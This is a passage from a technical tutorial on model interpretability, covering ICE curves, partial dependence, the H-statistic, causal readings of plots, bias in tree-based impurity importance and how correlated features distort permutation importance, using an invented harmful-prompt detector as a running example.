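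Colouring the curves by a second feature can show what separates them. In the crossing example, colouring by length would give the rising curves one colour and the falling curves another. Plotting the curves' slopes instead of their heights shows where in the feature's range an interaction occurs. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the slopes for $X_3$ differed mostly between −0.025 and 0.025, close to the true switching point of 0.

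Marking each case's real value on its individual curve shows which stretches have no data behind them. In a model of white wine ratings, the curves for many wines with little alcohol fell as pH increased and then turned upwards. The marks showed that the data contained no such wines in the upward stretch, so the model had probably carried over the trend from stronger wines.

Curves can also diverge by chance. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists noise, overfitting and limited data as possible reasons. A spurious interaction is misleading as evidence about what makes prompts harmful, but it still affects which prompts a deployed detector blocks, so an auditor of the detector should report it.

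Goldstein and colleagues designed a visual test for interactions. They fit a model without interactions, use it to generate 19 artificial datasets, train the original kind of model on each, and hide the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The real plot was easy to pick out in the depression trial but not for pH in the wine data, so the evidence for an interaction involving pH was modest.

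### Two-feature plots and the H-statistic

An analyst can see how two features combine by setting both and averaging the predictions for each pair of values. The resulting surface is usually drawn as a heat map. For the crossing detector, it would show high scores where length and perplexity are both high or both low, and low scores where one is high and the other low. Friedman used such plots to study a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. The model's predictions hardly changed with gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, or with zirconium when gallium was at its lowest, but the effect of each grew as the other increased.

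The strength of an interaction is the part of this surface that the two separate curves cannot explain. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5. Fixing one feature raises it to 10, and fixing the other lowers it to 3. Without an interaction, fixing both should give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The actual value is 12, so the interaction contributes 4.

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) turned this idea into a score, the H-statistic. After shifting every partial dependence function to have a mean of zero, they compute

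$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i\left[\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-\text{PD}_j(x_{ij})-\text{PD}_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

The numerator sums the squared remainders over all cases, and the denominator sums the squared height of the two-feature surface. A value of 0 means no interaction. In the crossing detector, both separate curves are flat if perplexity and length are independent, so the interaction accounts for all the variation and $H^2$ is 1. The previous section described a detector that flags a prompt only if it is long and has high perplexity, with each property present in half of the prompts. For that detector, the surface is 0.75 above the mean for long prompts with high perplexity and 0.25 below it for all others. The separate curves account for two thirds of this variation, so $H^2$ is 1/3.

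A similar statistic measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others combined, so an analyst can use it to quickly decide which pairs to examine.

Because the H-statistic is a fraction of the pair's own effect, it can be large for two features that hardly affect the predictions. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model's predictions instead when only influential interactions matter. Chance patterns in the training data also push the statistic above zero. To estimate by how much, they generate artificial data from a model without interactions, retrain on it, and recompute the statistic. In a simulation with 100 features, eight of which mattered, they subtracted the average of ten such runs and correctly identified one interaction among three features and another between two.

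*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test with gradient-boosted trees in which the H-statistic missed the one true interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. This may be because irrelevant features have almost no effect, which makes the statistic's denominator so small that a little noise can inflate the result. It makes sense to compute the statistic only for features that matter to the model.

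### When does a curve show a causal effect?

A PDP shows how a detector's score responds when someone changes one column of its input. It is tempting to go further and conclude that changing the feature would make a prompt more or less harmful. Zhao and Hastie examined when such a conclusion is justified. They noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, a formula that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

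$$E[Y\mid do(X_j=v)]=\int E[Y\mid X_j=v,\,X_C=x_C]\,dP(x_C)$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set feature $j$ to $v$ in every case. The right side averages the expected outcome over the other features $X_C$, just as partial dependence averages a model's predictions. The two match if the model predicts the outcome well and the other features meet two conditions:

- **They must account for the common causes.** If something influences both the feature and the outcome, the other features must include it or otherwise block the path through which it links the two.
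- **They must not include consequences of the feature.** Holding a consequence fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

In the Boston housing data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves slope downwards near the centres. This suggests that buyers pay more for a central house when everything else about the area is equal. Distance probably also affects things like crime, which the ICE curves hold fixed, so the curves show only the direct effect of distance, which here is in the opposite direction to the total effect.

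Character count in the invented detector fails the condition about consequences, because adding ten polite sentences to a prompt also raises its token count and changes its perplexity, and both are features. The PDP for character count adds thousands of characters to a prompt without adding any tokens, which no user can do. It is therefore a poor guide even to how padding would change the detector's score. *Causal Dependence Plots* proposes plots that let the downstream features change along with the one under study, but they need a causal model of how the features affect each other.

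Even if we remove token count and perplexity from the detector, length and harm still have common causes. If the harmful prompts come from sources whose tools write long attacks, the source influences both. Without source ID as a feature, the PDP will rise with length, although padding does not make a request more dangerous. With source ID included, the model can rely on the source instead, and the length curve can become flat, which is causally correct. An auditor would normally want to remove source ID because it is a shortcut, but we need it to interpret the length curve causally. Even with source ID included, the writer's purpose may affect both length and harm, and no column records it.

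The ethics rating complicates a causal reading of the PDP for perplexity. Raters give harmful requests low grades, and they may do the same to gibberish because they can't understand it. The rating is then a collider, meaning a consequence of both perplexity and harm. Some prompts are rated 2 because they are harmful and others only because they are unreadable, so within this group gibberish looks like a sign of safety. A model that uses the rating may learn this pattern, and its PDP for perplexity may then slope downwards even if gibberish has no effect on harm. A causal reading therefore requires a model without the rating, even if the rating is the detector's best predictor.

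Zhao and Hastie stress that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment. Such an experiment is easy to run on a prompt detector. An auditor can add the ten polite sentences to a random half of the prompts, recompute every feature from the new text, and compare the scores of the two halves. The difference measures the total effect of padding on the score, including any effect through token count and perplexity. To check whether the padding also changed how harmful the prompts are, people who don't know the purpose of the test can label both halves for harm.

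## Why do tree-based importance scores favour features with many distinct values?

Tree models come with importance scores, which the software collects during training with almost no extra computation. The most common is impurity importance. It is the default for both random forests and gradient boosting in scikit-learn (Zhou and Hooker, 2019, *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*). Impurity importance tends to overrate features with many distinct values, even when they are pure noise. In the invented detector, the bias favours perplexity, character count and source ID over the ethics rating, which has only five values.

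### From impurity to an importance score

Impurity measures how mixed the classes are in a group of cases. Classification trees usually use the Gini impurity, which is the probability that two random draws from the group have different labels. If a share $p$ of the group is harmful, it is

$$G=1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p)$$

A group with only one class has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture of two classes has an impurity of 0.5. The invented detector's 10,000 prompts are 5% harmful, so their impurity before any split is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

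A split's credit is the amount by which it reduces impurity. Suppose the first split separates prompts with perplexity above 1,000 from the rest. Of the 400 prompts above that value, 300 are harmful, so their impurity is 0.375. Of the other 9,600, 200 are harmful, so their impurity is 0.041. The average of the two, weighted by the number of prompts, is 0.054. The impurity before the split was 0.095, so the split reduces it by 0.041.

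Suppose the tree then splits the 400 prompts with high perplexity by ethics rating, which lowers their impurity by 0.214. Only 4% of all prompts reach this split, so the ethics rating receives 0.04 × 0.214 = 0.0086. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of these credits over all its splits in a tree, averaged over the trees:

$$\text{Imp}_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{m\,\in\,S_{t,j}}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\Delta_m$$

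Here $T$ is the number of trees, $S_{t,j}$ is the set of splits on feature $j$ in tree $t$, $n$ is the number of training cases, $n_m$ is the number that reach split $m$, and $\Delta_m$ is the drop in impurity at split $m$. The score is also called Gini importance, split-improvement or mean decrease in impurity (MDI).

### Gain and split count in boosted trees

Later trees in a boosted model predict the errors left by the earlier ones, so the mix of classes in a group no longer measures how much a split helps. Boosting libraries such as XGBoost therefore report gain, an estimate of how much a split reduces the training loss. They may also report the split count, the number of times the trees split on a feature. A split near the bottom of a tree that affects ten prompts adds as much to this count as a split at the top that affects all of them.

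A feature's gain can be totalled or averaged over its splits, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the ethics rating has one split with a gain of 100 and character count has 50 splits with a gain of 5 each. Character count leads by total gain (250 to 100) and by split count (50 to 1), but the ethics rating leads by average gain (100 to 5). An auditor who receives a chart labelled "feature importance" from a boosting library needs to know which score it shows.

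### Why more possible splits earn more credit by chance

A tree can split a group of prompts on a binary feature in only one way. The ethics rating allows four splits, because a cut-off can fall between any two neighbouring values. A numeric feature with a different value for each of $n$ cases allows $n-1$, so perplexity allows almost 10,000 at the top of a tree.

An unordered feature with $k$ categories has $2^{k-1}-1$ possible splits, because a tree can send any subset of the categories to one side. Four categories allow seven splits, and the 500 source codes allow about $10^{150}$. When there are only two classes, an algorithm can sort the codes by their share of harmful prompts and test just the 499 cut-offs in that order, which always include the best split.

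The tree keeps whichever split reduces impurity most. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare this to multiple testing, where the best result from many tests on noise will often look like a real effect.

The size of the effect follows from a link between the Gini impurity and the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far a table of counts departs from what we would expect if two variables were unrelated. Suppose a split sends a share $w$ of $n$ cases to the left, and the harmful shares on the two sides are $p_l$ and $p_r$. Then

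$$\Delta=2w(1-w)(p_l-p_r)^2,\qquad \chi^2=\frac{n\,w(1-w)(p_l-p_r)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Combining the two gives

$$\Delta=2p(1-p)\,\frac{\chi^2}{n}$$

For a single split fixed in advance on a noise feature, $\chi^2$ averages about 1. In 100 rows with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the average drop in impurity is therefore 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005. Even one split gives an average above zero because its two sides almost never have exactly the same share of harmful cases.

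Now suppose the noise feature has 20 unordered categories with five rows each. Because five is odd, every category has a majority class, which contains 3.4 of the five rows on average. A tree can send the categories with a harmful majority to one side and the rest to the other. This split gets 69% of the training rows right and reduces the impurity by roughly 0.07, about 14 times as much as the fixed split. The best cut-off on a continuous noise feature typically gives a reduction between these two, because neighbouring cut-offs divide the rows almost identically and so give the tree fewer separate chances to find a split that happens to match the labels.

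### Why deep trees make the bias worse

We might expect the bias to fade in a large dataset, since $n$ is in the denominator. At the top of a tree it does. Further down, each split sees only the $n_m$ cases that reach it, so chance differences are large again. The importance score multiplies the drop in impurity by $n_m/n$, which cancels the $n_m$ and leaves

$$\frac{n_m}{n}\,\Delta_m=2p_m(1-p_m)\,\frac{\chi^2_m}{n}$$

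where $p_m$ is the harmful share among the cases that reach the split. For a given class mix and $\chi^2$, a noise split among 20 prompts therefore earns as much credit as one among 2,000, and a deep tree can contain hundreds of small splits. In the invented detector's data, a noise split in an evenly mixed group with a $\chi^2$ of 5 earns 0.00025. A hundred of them add up to 0.025, more than half the credit for the useful split on perplexity.

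Features with many values get most of these splits because they are more likely to offer the best split by chance, and a tree can split on them repeatedly. Once a tree has split on a binary feature, it can't split on it again further down, because all the prompts on each side have the same value.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, show how far this can go. If a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class, it removes all the impurity in its training data and credits all of it to the features, even if every one of them is noise. They also prove an upper limit on the total importance that noise features can expect to receive in a tree:

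$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

Here $d$ is the maximum depth, $m$ is the minimum number of cases in a leaf, $p$ is now the number of features and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the useful ones. Because the limit is inversely proportional to $m$, Li and colleagues suggest growing shallow trees or computing importance only from the upper levels of deep ones. They expect the bias to be very small if $m$ is larger than about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 prompts per leaf for a dataset of 10,000. Random forest software often allows leaves with a single case.

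*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) proves that a feature's impurity importance in one tree, divided by the impurity before the first split, equals the $R^2$ of a prediction that uses only the tree's splits on that feature. The calculation uses the tree's training data, so overfitting raises the score, just as it raises accuracy on that data.

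### How strongly the bias shows in experiments

Strobl and colleagues tested the standard importance scores of random forests on simulated data with 120 cases and a binary outcome. One feature was continuous and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

In the first simulation, all five features were noise, so a sound score would have been about equal for each. Forests split more often on features with more categories, and impurity importance was even more biased towards those features than split count was. In the second simulation, only the binary feature influenced the outcome. Even when the chance of a positive outcome was 30% for one of its values and 70% for the other, its average impurity importance was only slightly higher than when it was noise, and did not distinguish it from the four noise features.

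Permutation importance on out-of-bag cases did better, because the average score of each noise feature was close to zero. *Oblique Random Forests*, a guide to tree models from NeuroData, recommends permutation importance as an alternative without the flaws of impurity importance. Strobl and colleagues' results support this only partly. The scores of noise features with many categories varied much more from run to run, so one of them could easily come first in a single analysis. With outcome rates of 45% and 55%, the binary feature had the highest permutation importance in 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five features at random. With rates of 30% and 70%, it came first in 93% of runs.

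The bias can also make predictions worse. In the 30% and 70% case, the best possible classifier would be wrong 30% of the time, but the ordinary forest was wrong 40% of the time because many of its splits were on noise.

Zhou and Hooker found the same bias in a forest trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They added a column of random numbers to the 13 real features and trained the forest on 5,000 people. Impurity importance ranked the random column third. The top three also included a survey weight, which records how many people in the population each respondent represents and is unlikely to predict income.

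The bias was much weaker in the Boston housing data, where nearly all the features are continuous. The random column still ranked above some real features, but correcting the scores did not change the top two features. Strobl and colleagues conclude that the problem does not arise when all features are continuous or all have the same number of categories. A safety classifier that combines ratings, lengths and identifiers meets neither condition.

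### What bootstrap sampling adds

A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data, called a bootstrap sample. Strobl and colleagues found that drawing this sample with replacement favours features with many categories, even if the method for choosing splits is unbiased.

Chi-squared tests on noise features showed that bootstrap sampling made the noise look related to the outcome. In the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In bootstrap samples of the same data, they shifted towards zero because the repeated and missing cases exaggerate the small chance differences in the original data. The effect is largest for features with many categories, because each category contains few cases and one duplicate can noticeably change its share of positive outcomes.

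Drawing a sample smaller than the dataset, without replacement, solves the bias from bootstrap sampling. Adding data does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with the dataset. Strobl and colleagues drew 63.2% of the cases, about the share of distinct cases in a bootstrap sample. In ordinary forests, sampling this way made almost no difference because the bias in choosing splits was much larger.

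### Repairing the trees or the score

One fix is to change how trees choose their splits. An ordinary tree searches all features and cut-offs at once. A conditional inference tree first tests whether each feature is related to the label, picks the feature with the smallest p-value, and then looks for the best cut-off on that feature. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a feature with 20 categories needs a stronger association than a binary one to get the same p-value.

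The R function cforest builds forests of these trees. When Strobl and colleagues combined it with sampling without replacement, the binary feature ranked first by permutation importance in 37% of runs in the hardest version of their simulation, up from 19%. In the easiest version, it ranked first in 99% of runs, and the error rate fell from 40% to 34%. However, the analysis took 4.8 seconds instead of 0.2 on a dataset of 876 cases. Another drawback for auditors is that cforest trains a new model, so its importance scores don't describe the forest a company has already deployed.

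Other repairs keep the trained forest and correct the score. Zhou and Hooker's method combines the class shares in the training data with those in held-out data, for which they use each tree's out-of-bag cases. If $p$ and $p'$ are the harmful shares of a group in the two datasets, they replace the Gini impurity with

$$G'=1-p\,p'-(1-p)(1-p')$$

Suppose a split divides an evenly mixed group into two halves that are 70% and 30% harmful in the training data. The ordinary credit is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. If the feature is noise, both halves should be about 50% harmful in the held-out data, so $G'$ is 0.5 before and after the split and the credit is zero. If the halves are also 70% and 30% harmful in the held-out data, the credit is again 0.08. If those percentages are reversed, it is −0.08.

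Zhou and Hooker prove that the expected score is zero for a feature that is independent of the label in every region of the data. A feature that is merely correlated with a useful one does not meet this condition. The scores of noise features with many values still vary more than those of other noise features, although they are now centred on zero.

Li and colleagues show that recomputing the ordinary impurity on out-of-bag cases alone hardly helps, because the recalculated drop in impurity can never be negative, so chance differences still add up. For their own score, MDI-oob, they first calculate how much a feature's splits raise or lower the prediction for each case. They then multiply these contributions by the labels and average the result over the out-of-bag cases. The same calculation on the training cases gives exactly the ordinary impurity importance. But contributions learned from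 noise are unrelated to the labels of out-of-bag cases, so they tend to cancel out.

Another approach estimates the bias and subtracts it. The analyst adds noise features with the same structure as the real ones and measures how much importance they receive. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a version that is almost as fast to compute as ordinary impurity importance.

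The table shows results from two simulations, each with 1,000 cases. Zhou and Hooker used ten features, of which only a binary one carried information, and its signal was weak (positive rates of 45% and 55% for its two values). The table gives that feature's average rank, where 1 is best. Li and colleagues used 50 features and chose the five useful ones from the ten with the fewest distinct values. For their simulation, the table gives the AUROC for separating useful features from noise.

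| Score | Rank, depth 3 | Rank, depth 10 | AUROC, leaves of 1 or more | AUROC, leaves of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impurity importance | 4.10 | 10.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag cases | – | – | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| cforest | 1.32 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Nembrini and colleagues | 1.64 | 1.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 1.39 | 1.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| MDI-oob | – | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |
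| Permutation importance | – | – | 0.49 | 0.50 |

In deep trees, ordinary impurity importance ranked the only useful feature last in every one of Zhou and Hooker's 100 repetitions. An AUROC of 0.12 is also far worse than guessing, since it means a noise feature outranked a useful one in 88% of comparisons. Increasing the leaf size alone raised the AUROC to 0.63. Permutation importance did no better than chance in this test. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak for the forest to predict well, so permuting a feature could not reduce its accuracy much.

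Agarwal and colleagues went further with a score called MDI+. Because a tree's predictions are the same as those of a linear regression on its splits, they can refit that regression in a way that overfits less. MDI+ works as follows for each tree:

1. Turn every split into an input for a regression, and add the original features as further inputs.
2. Fit the regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks the weights of splits on noise.
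3. Predict each case using coefficients estimated without that case and only the inputs that come from the feature under study.
4. Compare the predictions with the labels, using a measure such as $R^2$ or log loss.

In a simulation much like the one by Strobl and colleagues, with between 50 and 1,000 cases, MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance all identified the informative binary feature, but ordinary impurity importance did not. MDI+ had a clearer advantage over the other corrected scores in data on how cancer cells respond to 24 drugs. For 22 of the drugs, its ten top-ranked genes changed least across 32 random splits of the data, while MDI-oob and permutation importance were considerably less stable. *Local MDI+* (2025) adapts the method to explain single predictions. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) points out that SHAP values for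 trees have a similar bias when the calculation includes training cases.

### When the source ID is noise

Suppose first that harm in the invented detector's data is unrelated to the source, and that each of the 500 sources has on average one harmful prompt among its 20 or so. By chance, about 26% of the sources will have two or more. If a tree splits these sources from the rest, 11.8% of the prompts on their side are harmful, compared with 2.6% on the other, and the impurity falls by 0.0033. A single fixed split on noise would reduce the impurity by an average of 0.095/10,000, which is about 350 times less.

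Among new prompts from the same sources, 5% would be harmful on each side of this split, so the source ID's permutation importance on held-out prompts is close to zero. Zhou and Hooker's score and MDI-oob would also remove the importance that the source ID gains from this split.

### When the source ID gives away the label

In the version of the data described at the beginning, all 500 harmful prompts come from 25 sources that contain no harmless ones. One split can separate these 25 sources from the other 475. The impurity then falls from 0.095 to zero, and the source ID receives all the importance in that tree.

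None of the repairs above will lower this score, because the association between source and harm is real in these data. If the developers hold out a random fifth of the prompts and the detector relies only on the source ID, it will catch every harmful held-out prompt. Shuffling the source IDs leaves only 5% of those harmful prompts with an attack source's code, so recall falls from 100% to 5%, and the source ID appears both important and useful for new prompts.

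The detector then receives a prompt from a source that was not in its training data. If the software treats the codes as numbers, the new code goes left or right depending on the number somebody assigned it. If the software sends unknown codes to the larger branch, the detector misses every attack from a new source.

Because a random division of the prompts leaves practically every source in the training data, the developers need to divide the sources instead:

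1. Divide the 500 sources into five groups, each with five attack sources and 95 harmless ones.
2. Train the detector on the prompts from four groups and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each group has served once as the test data, and average the results.
4. Compare the average with the result for a random division of the prompts.

A detector that relies only on the source ID would have an AUROC of 1 with the random split and about 0.5 with the split by source. The permutation importance of the source ID would also drop to around zero on the new sources, as it does for any feature when a model performs at chance. An auditor who looked only at the ranking from the new sources might conclude that the detector ignores the source, so the auditor needs to check the drop in AUROC before the ranking.

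Fomin's comparison, described earlier, is the strictest version of this test because it leaves out one dataset at a time. Across four language models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower than with all datasets mixed. The gap in accuracy for individual datasets ranged from 1 to 25 points, so an average can hide datasets on which a classifier fails badly.

Fomin also checked whether each feature's weight stayed stable when he left out datasets. He classed 28% to 44% of the top features, depending on the language model, as shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Developers of a tree-based detector could run a similar check by computing permutation importance separately for each group of test sources. A feature that is important for one group and useless for the other four probably reflects something peculiar to that group.

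Dividing by source has limits. With only five attack sources in each test group, the results can depend heavily on which sources are grouped together, so it helps to repeat the test with several groupings. Some sources may also be related, and those belong in the same group. For example, if ten of the 25 attack sources used the same tool to write their prompts and were split between groups, the detector could learn the tool's patterns from some of them and recognise the others. Its score would then overstate how well it would do against attacks written in another way.

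## Why do correlated features distort permutation importance and partial dependence?

Shuffling one column creates rows that combine values from different cases. These rows look like ordinary cases if the features are unrelated, but many are unlike anything in the data if the features are correlated. English text has about four characters per token, so a prompt of 6,000 characters has roughly 1,500 tokens. After we shuffle token count in the invented detector's data, the row for that prompt may list 12 tokens. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives a medical example in which a model includes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status then produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

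Such rows are common. Suppose character count and token count, which have a correlation of 0.9, both follow a bell curve on a suitable scale. Then about 42% of the shuffled prompts have a larger gap between the two standardised lengths than 99% of the real prompts do.

The detector scores each of these prompts, but its training data contained no examples with these combinations of values, so the scores depend on how that type of model extrapolates. Permutation importance and partial dependence both average over such predictions.

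### How a forest scores an impossible prompt

No training prompt resembles one with 6,000 characters and 12 tokens, so the leaf that sets its score contains only training prompts that are very different from it. These are long prompts if the tree split on character count, and short ones if it split on token count.

Suppose half of the detector's prompts are short and half are long, and that 2% of the short prompts and 8% of the long ones are harmful. Suppose also that the risk depends only on character count, and that in a small forest, half of the trees split on character count and half on token count.

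| Prompt | Trees that split on character count | Trees that split on token count | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few characters, few tokens (real) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Many characters, many tokens (real) | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Many characters, few tokens (from shuffling) | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Few characters, many tokens (from shuffling) | 2% | 8% | 5% |

Both kinds of tree give real prompts the same score because either split produces the same two groups, so we cannot tell from the training data that one kind is wrong. When we shuffle token count, half of the prompts receive a value from the other group and their scores move by 3 percentage points. With squared error as the loss, token count gets an importance of 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045, although it should be zero. Character count also gets 0.00045, but its importance would be 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0018 in a model that had learned the true rule.

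Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with 200 simulated points. The outcome equaled $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ within the range of the data, but also changed with $x_2$ outside it. In one illustration, a shuffled point could share a leaf with almost any point in the training data, depending on the tree. With independent features, it could have shared a leaf only with nearby points, and its prediction would have been reasonable.

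### Why trees split on a stand-in

Each split in a random forest uses the best feature from a random subset. When that subset includes token count but not character count, the feature that really matters, a tree can split on token count because it is almost as good.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, show how important a feature can appear when it only stands in for features correlated with it. They simulated 500 datasets of 2,000 cases each from a linear equation with 12 features and trained random forests of 5,000 trees. Four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were uncorrelated, and two of them had coefficients of −5.

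The fourth feature had no effect of its own, but its correlation with the outcome was 0.79 because it was correlated with the other three. A regression on the fourth feature alone would give it a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. The two features with coefficients of −5 had correlations of only −0.36 with the outcome. The first split of a tree compares features one at a time, so it ranks the fourth feature above those two.

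Correlated features also had higher permutation importance than uncorrelated features with coefficients of the same size. The distortion shrank when each split could choose from eight features instead of one or three, probably because a stronger member of the correlated group was then usually available. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the coefficients to zero, the correlated features scored almost the same as the others. Correlation can therefore spread or exaggerate a signal that exists in a group of features, but it did not make a group of pure noise look important.

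### A simulation with known coefficients

To find out how far the rankings can go wrong, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from an equation with ten features:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.1. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, 50 datasets of 2,000 observations were generated, and a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model were trained on each dataset. The correct ranking puts $x_{10}$ first and $x_9$ second, followed by a tie among $x_1$ through $x_5$.

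Permutation importance produced this ranking for all three kinds of model when the correlation was 0, but only for the linear model when it was 0.9. For the forest and the neural network, the higher correlation led it to rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Breiman's out-of-bag version had the same problem in the forest.

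The leaves that extend to impossible points explain why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why two equally useful features both gain. Hooker and Mentch attribute the second effect to the number of splits. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together, the outcome rises by about 1.9 per unit of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is not held fixed, more than the 1.5 for $x_{10}$. The trees therefore split on the pair more often than its coefficients justify, and shuffling either feature gives it values that conflict with the other.

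Hooker and colleagues point out that shortening a list of features by repeatedly dropping the lowest-ranked one could keep both members of a correlated pair and discard features that predict the outcome better.

More data reduces this distortion but doesn't always remove it. In a second experiment, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were 0.8, so they tied with $x_8$ and should have had an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. Their correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the pair look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, more data brought the pair's average rank closer to 4, but never below 5.

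Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that the versions of permutation importance in the main random forest packages converge to different quantities as the sample grows, so two packages can give different scores for the same data even when the sample is large.

### Neural networks extrapolate erratically

Every forest trained on such data will blend the two corners in a similar way, so the error is systematic. Neural networks are less consistent. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data where only $x_1$ mattered and measured how much their predictions differed at each point. The predictions were similar where there was data, but the spread between them grew sharply away from it. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the cause is similar to what makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly beyond the range of the points they fit.

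These swings raise permutation importance because squared error grows whether a prediction is too high or too low. An auditor who can retrain a network several times from different random starting weights may notice the problem, because the importance scores of the correlated features will vary. Retraining a forest would reveal much less, because its scores would stay about the same each time despite being wrong.

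### The effect on PDPs and ICE curves

In the small forest above, the PDP for token count rises from 3.5% for few tokens (half of the prompts at 2% and half at 5%) to 6.5% for many. The correct curve is flat at 5%. The PDP for character count also rises from 3.5% to 6.5%, when it should rise from 2% to 8%. An auditor would conclude that both lengths have a moderate effect.

In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, the neural networks' PDPs for $x_1$ varied more between runs when the correlation was 0.9. The networks' ICE curves departed considerably from the true straight lines, even though each plotted curve was an average over 50 runs. Forests normally flatten a relationship near the edges of the data, but they seemed to do this less for the correlated feature than for the independent ones. As a result, the correlated feature's curve looked steeper than the others, although the coefficients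 were the same.

In the simpler simulation with two features, the ICE curves followed the true relationship fairly well near real data but could be far from it elsewhere. A reader can look only at the part of each curve near real data, but averaging just those parts into a new PDP would cause another error. At high character counts, the average would include only prompts that also have many tokens, so any effect of token count would look like an effect of character count. Accumulated local effects, covered in the next section, avoid this by averaging small changes in predictions instead of the predictions themselves.

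### When near-duplicates each look weak

Correlation can also make useful features look unimportant. Suppose a linear detector uses character count, scaled to a variance of 1, with a coefficient of 0.06. By the formula for linear models, its importance is 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072. If the developers add a near-copy and the model divides the weight equally, each coefficient is 0.03 and each importance is 0.0018. The detector relies on length as much as before, but each measure of length gets a quarter of the original score. If ten such features shared the weight equally, each would get a hundredth of the original score.

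Gregorutti and colleagues derived a general formula for this dilution. If $p$ features with a variance of 1 all have a correlation of $c$ with each other and the same covariance $\tau_0$ with the outcome, the importance of each in a correctly fitted linear model is

$$I_j=2\left(\frac{\tau_0}{1-c+pc}\right)^2$$

For two features with $\tau_0=0.7$, each feature's importance falls from 0.98 when they are uncorrelated to 0.27 when their correlation $c$ is 0.9. With ten such features and $c=0.9$, each has an importance of 0.012. Average random forest scores followed the formula in simulations, but the researchers could not derive an equivalent for classification.

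When features are correlated, a less informative feature can rank first. In one example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula for permutation importance gives each of the two correlated features only about 38% of the importance of an independent one, and the random forest also ranked them below the other four. After the elimination procedure removed one of the pair, the other ranked first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the ranking after every removal.

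Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two features both raise the outcome but tend to move in opposite directions, accurate prediction requires both, so shuffling either one increases the model's error more.

### Inflation or dilution?

These simulations seem to conflict because they hold different things constant. Hooker and Mentch kept the coefficients at 1 as they raised the correlation, so each correlated feature's total association with the outcome almost doubled. Gregorutti and colleagues kept the association fixed, so the coefficients shrank. Whether a score of 0.27 is too low depends on whether we want to know how informative a feature is by itself or how much weight the model gives it.

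Dilution therefore arises during training, when the model divides its reliance among the copies. Shuffling a feature after training adds no further dilution. The 2026 paper *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* shows that if a model uses two strongly correlated inputs, the permutation importance of each need not shrink as their correlation approaches 1.

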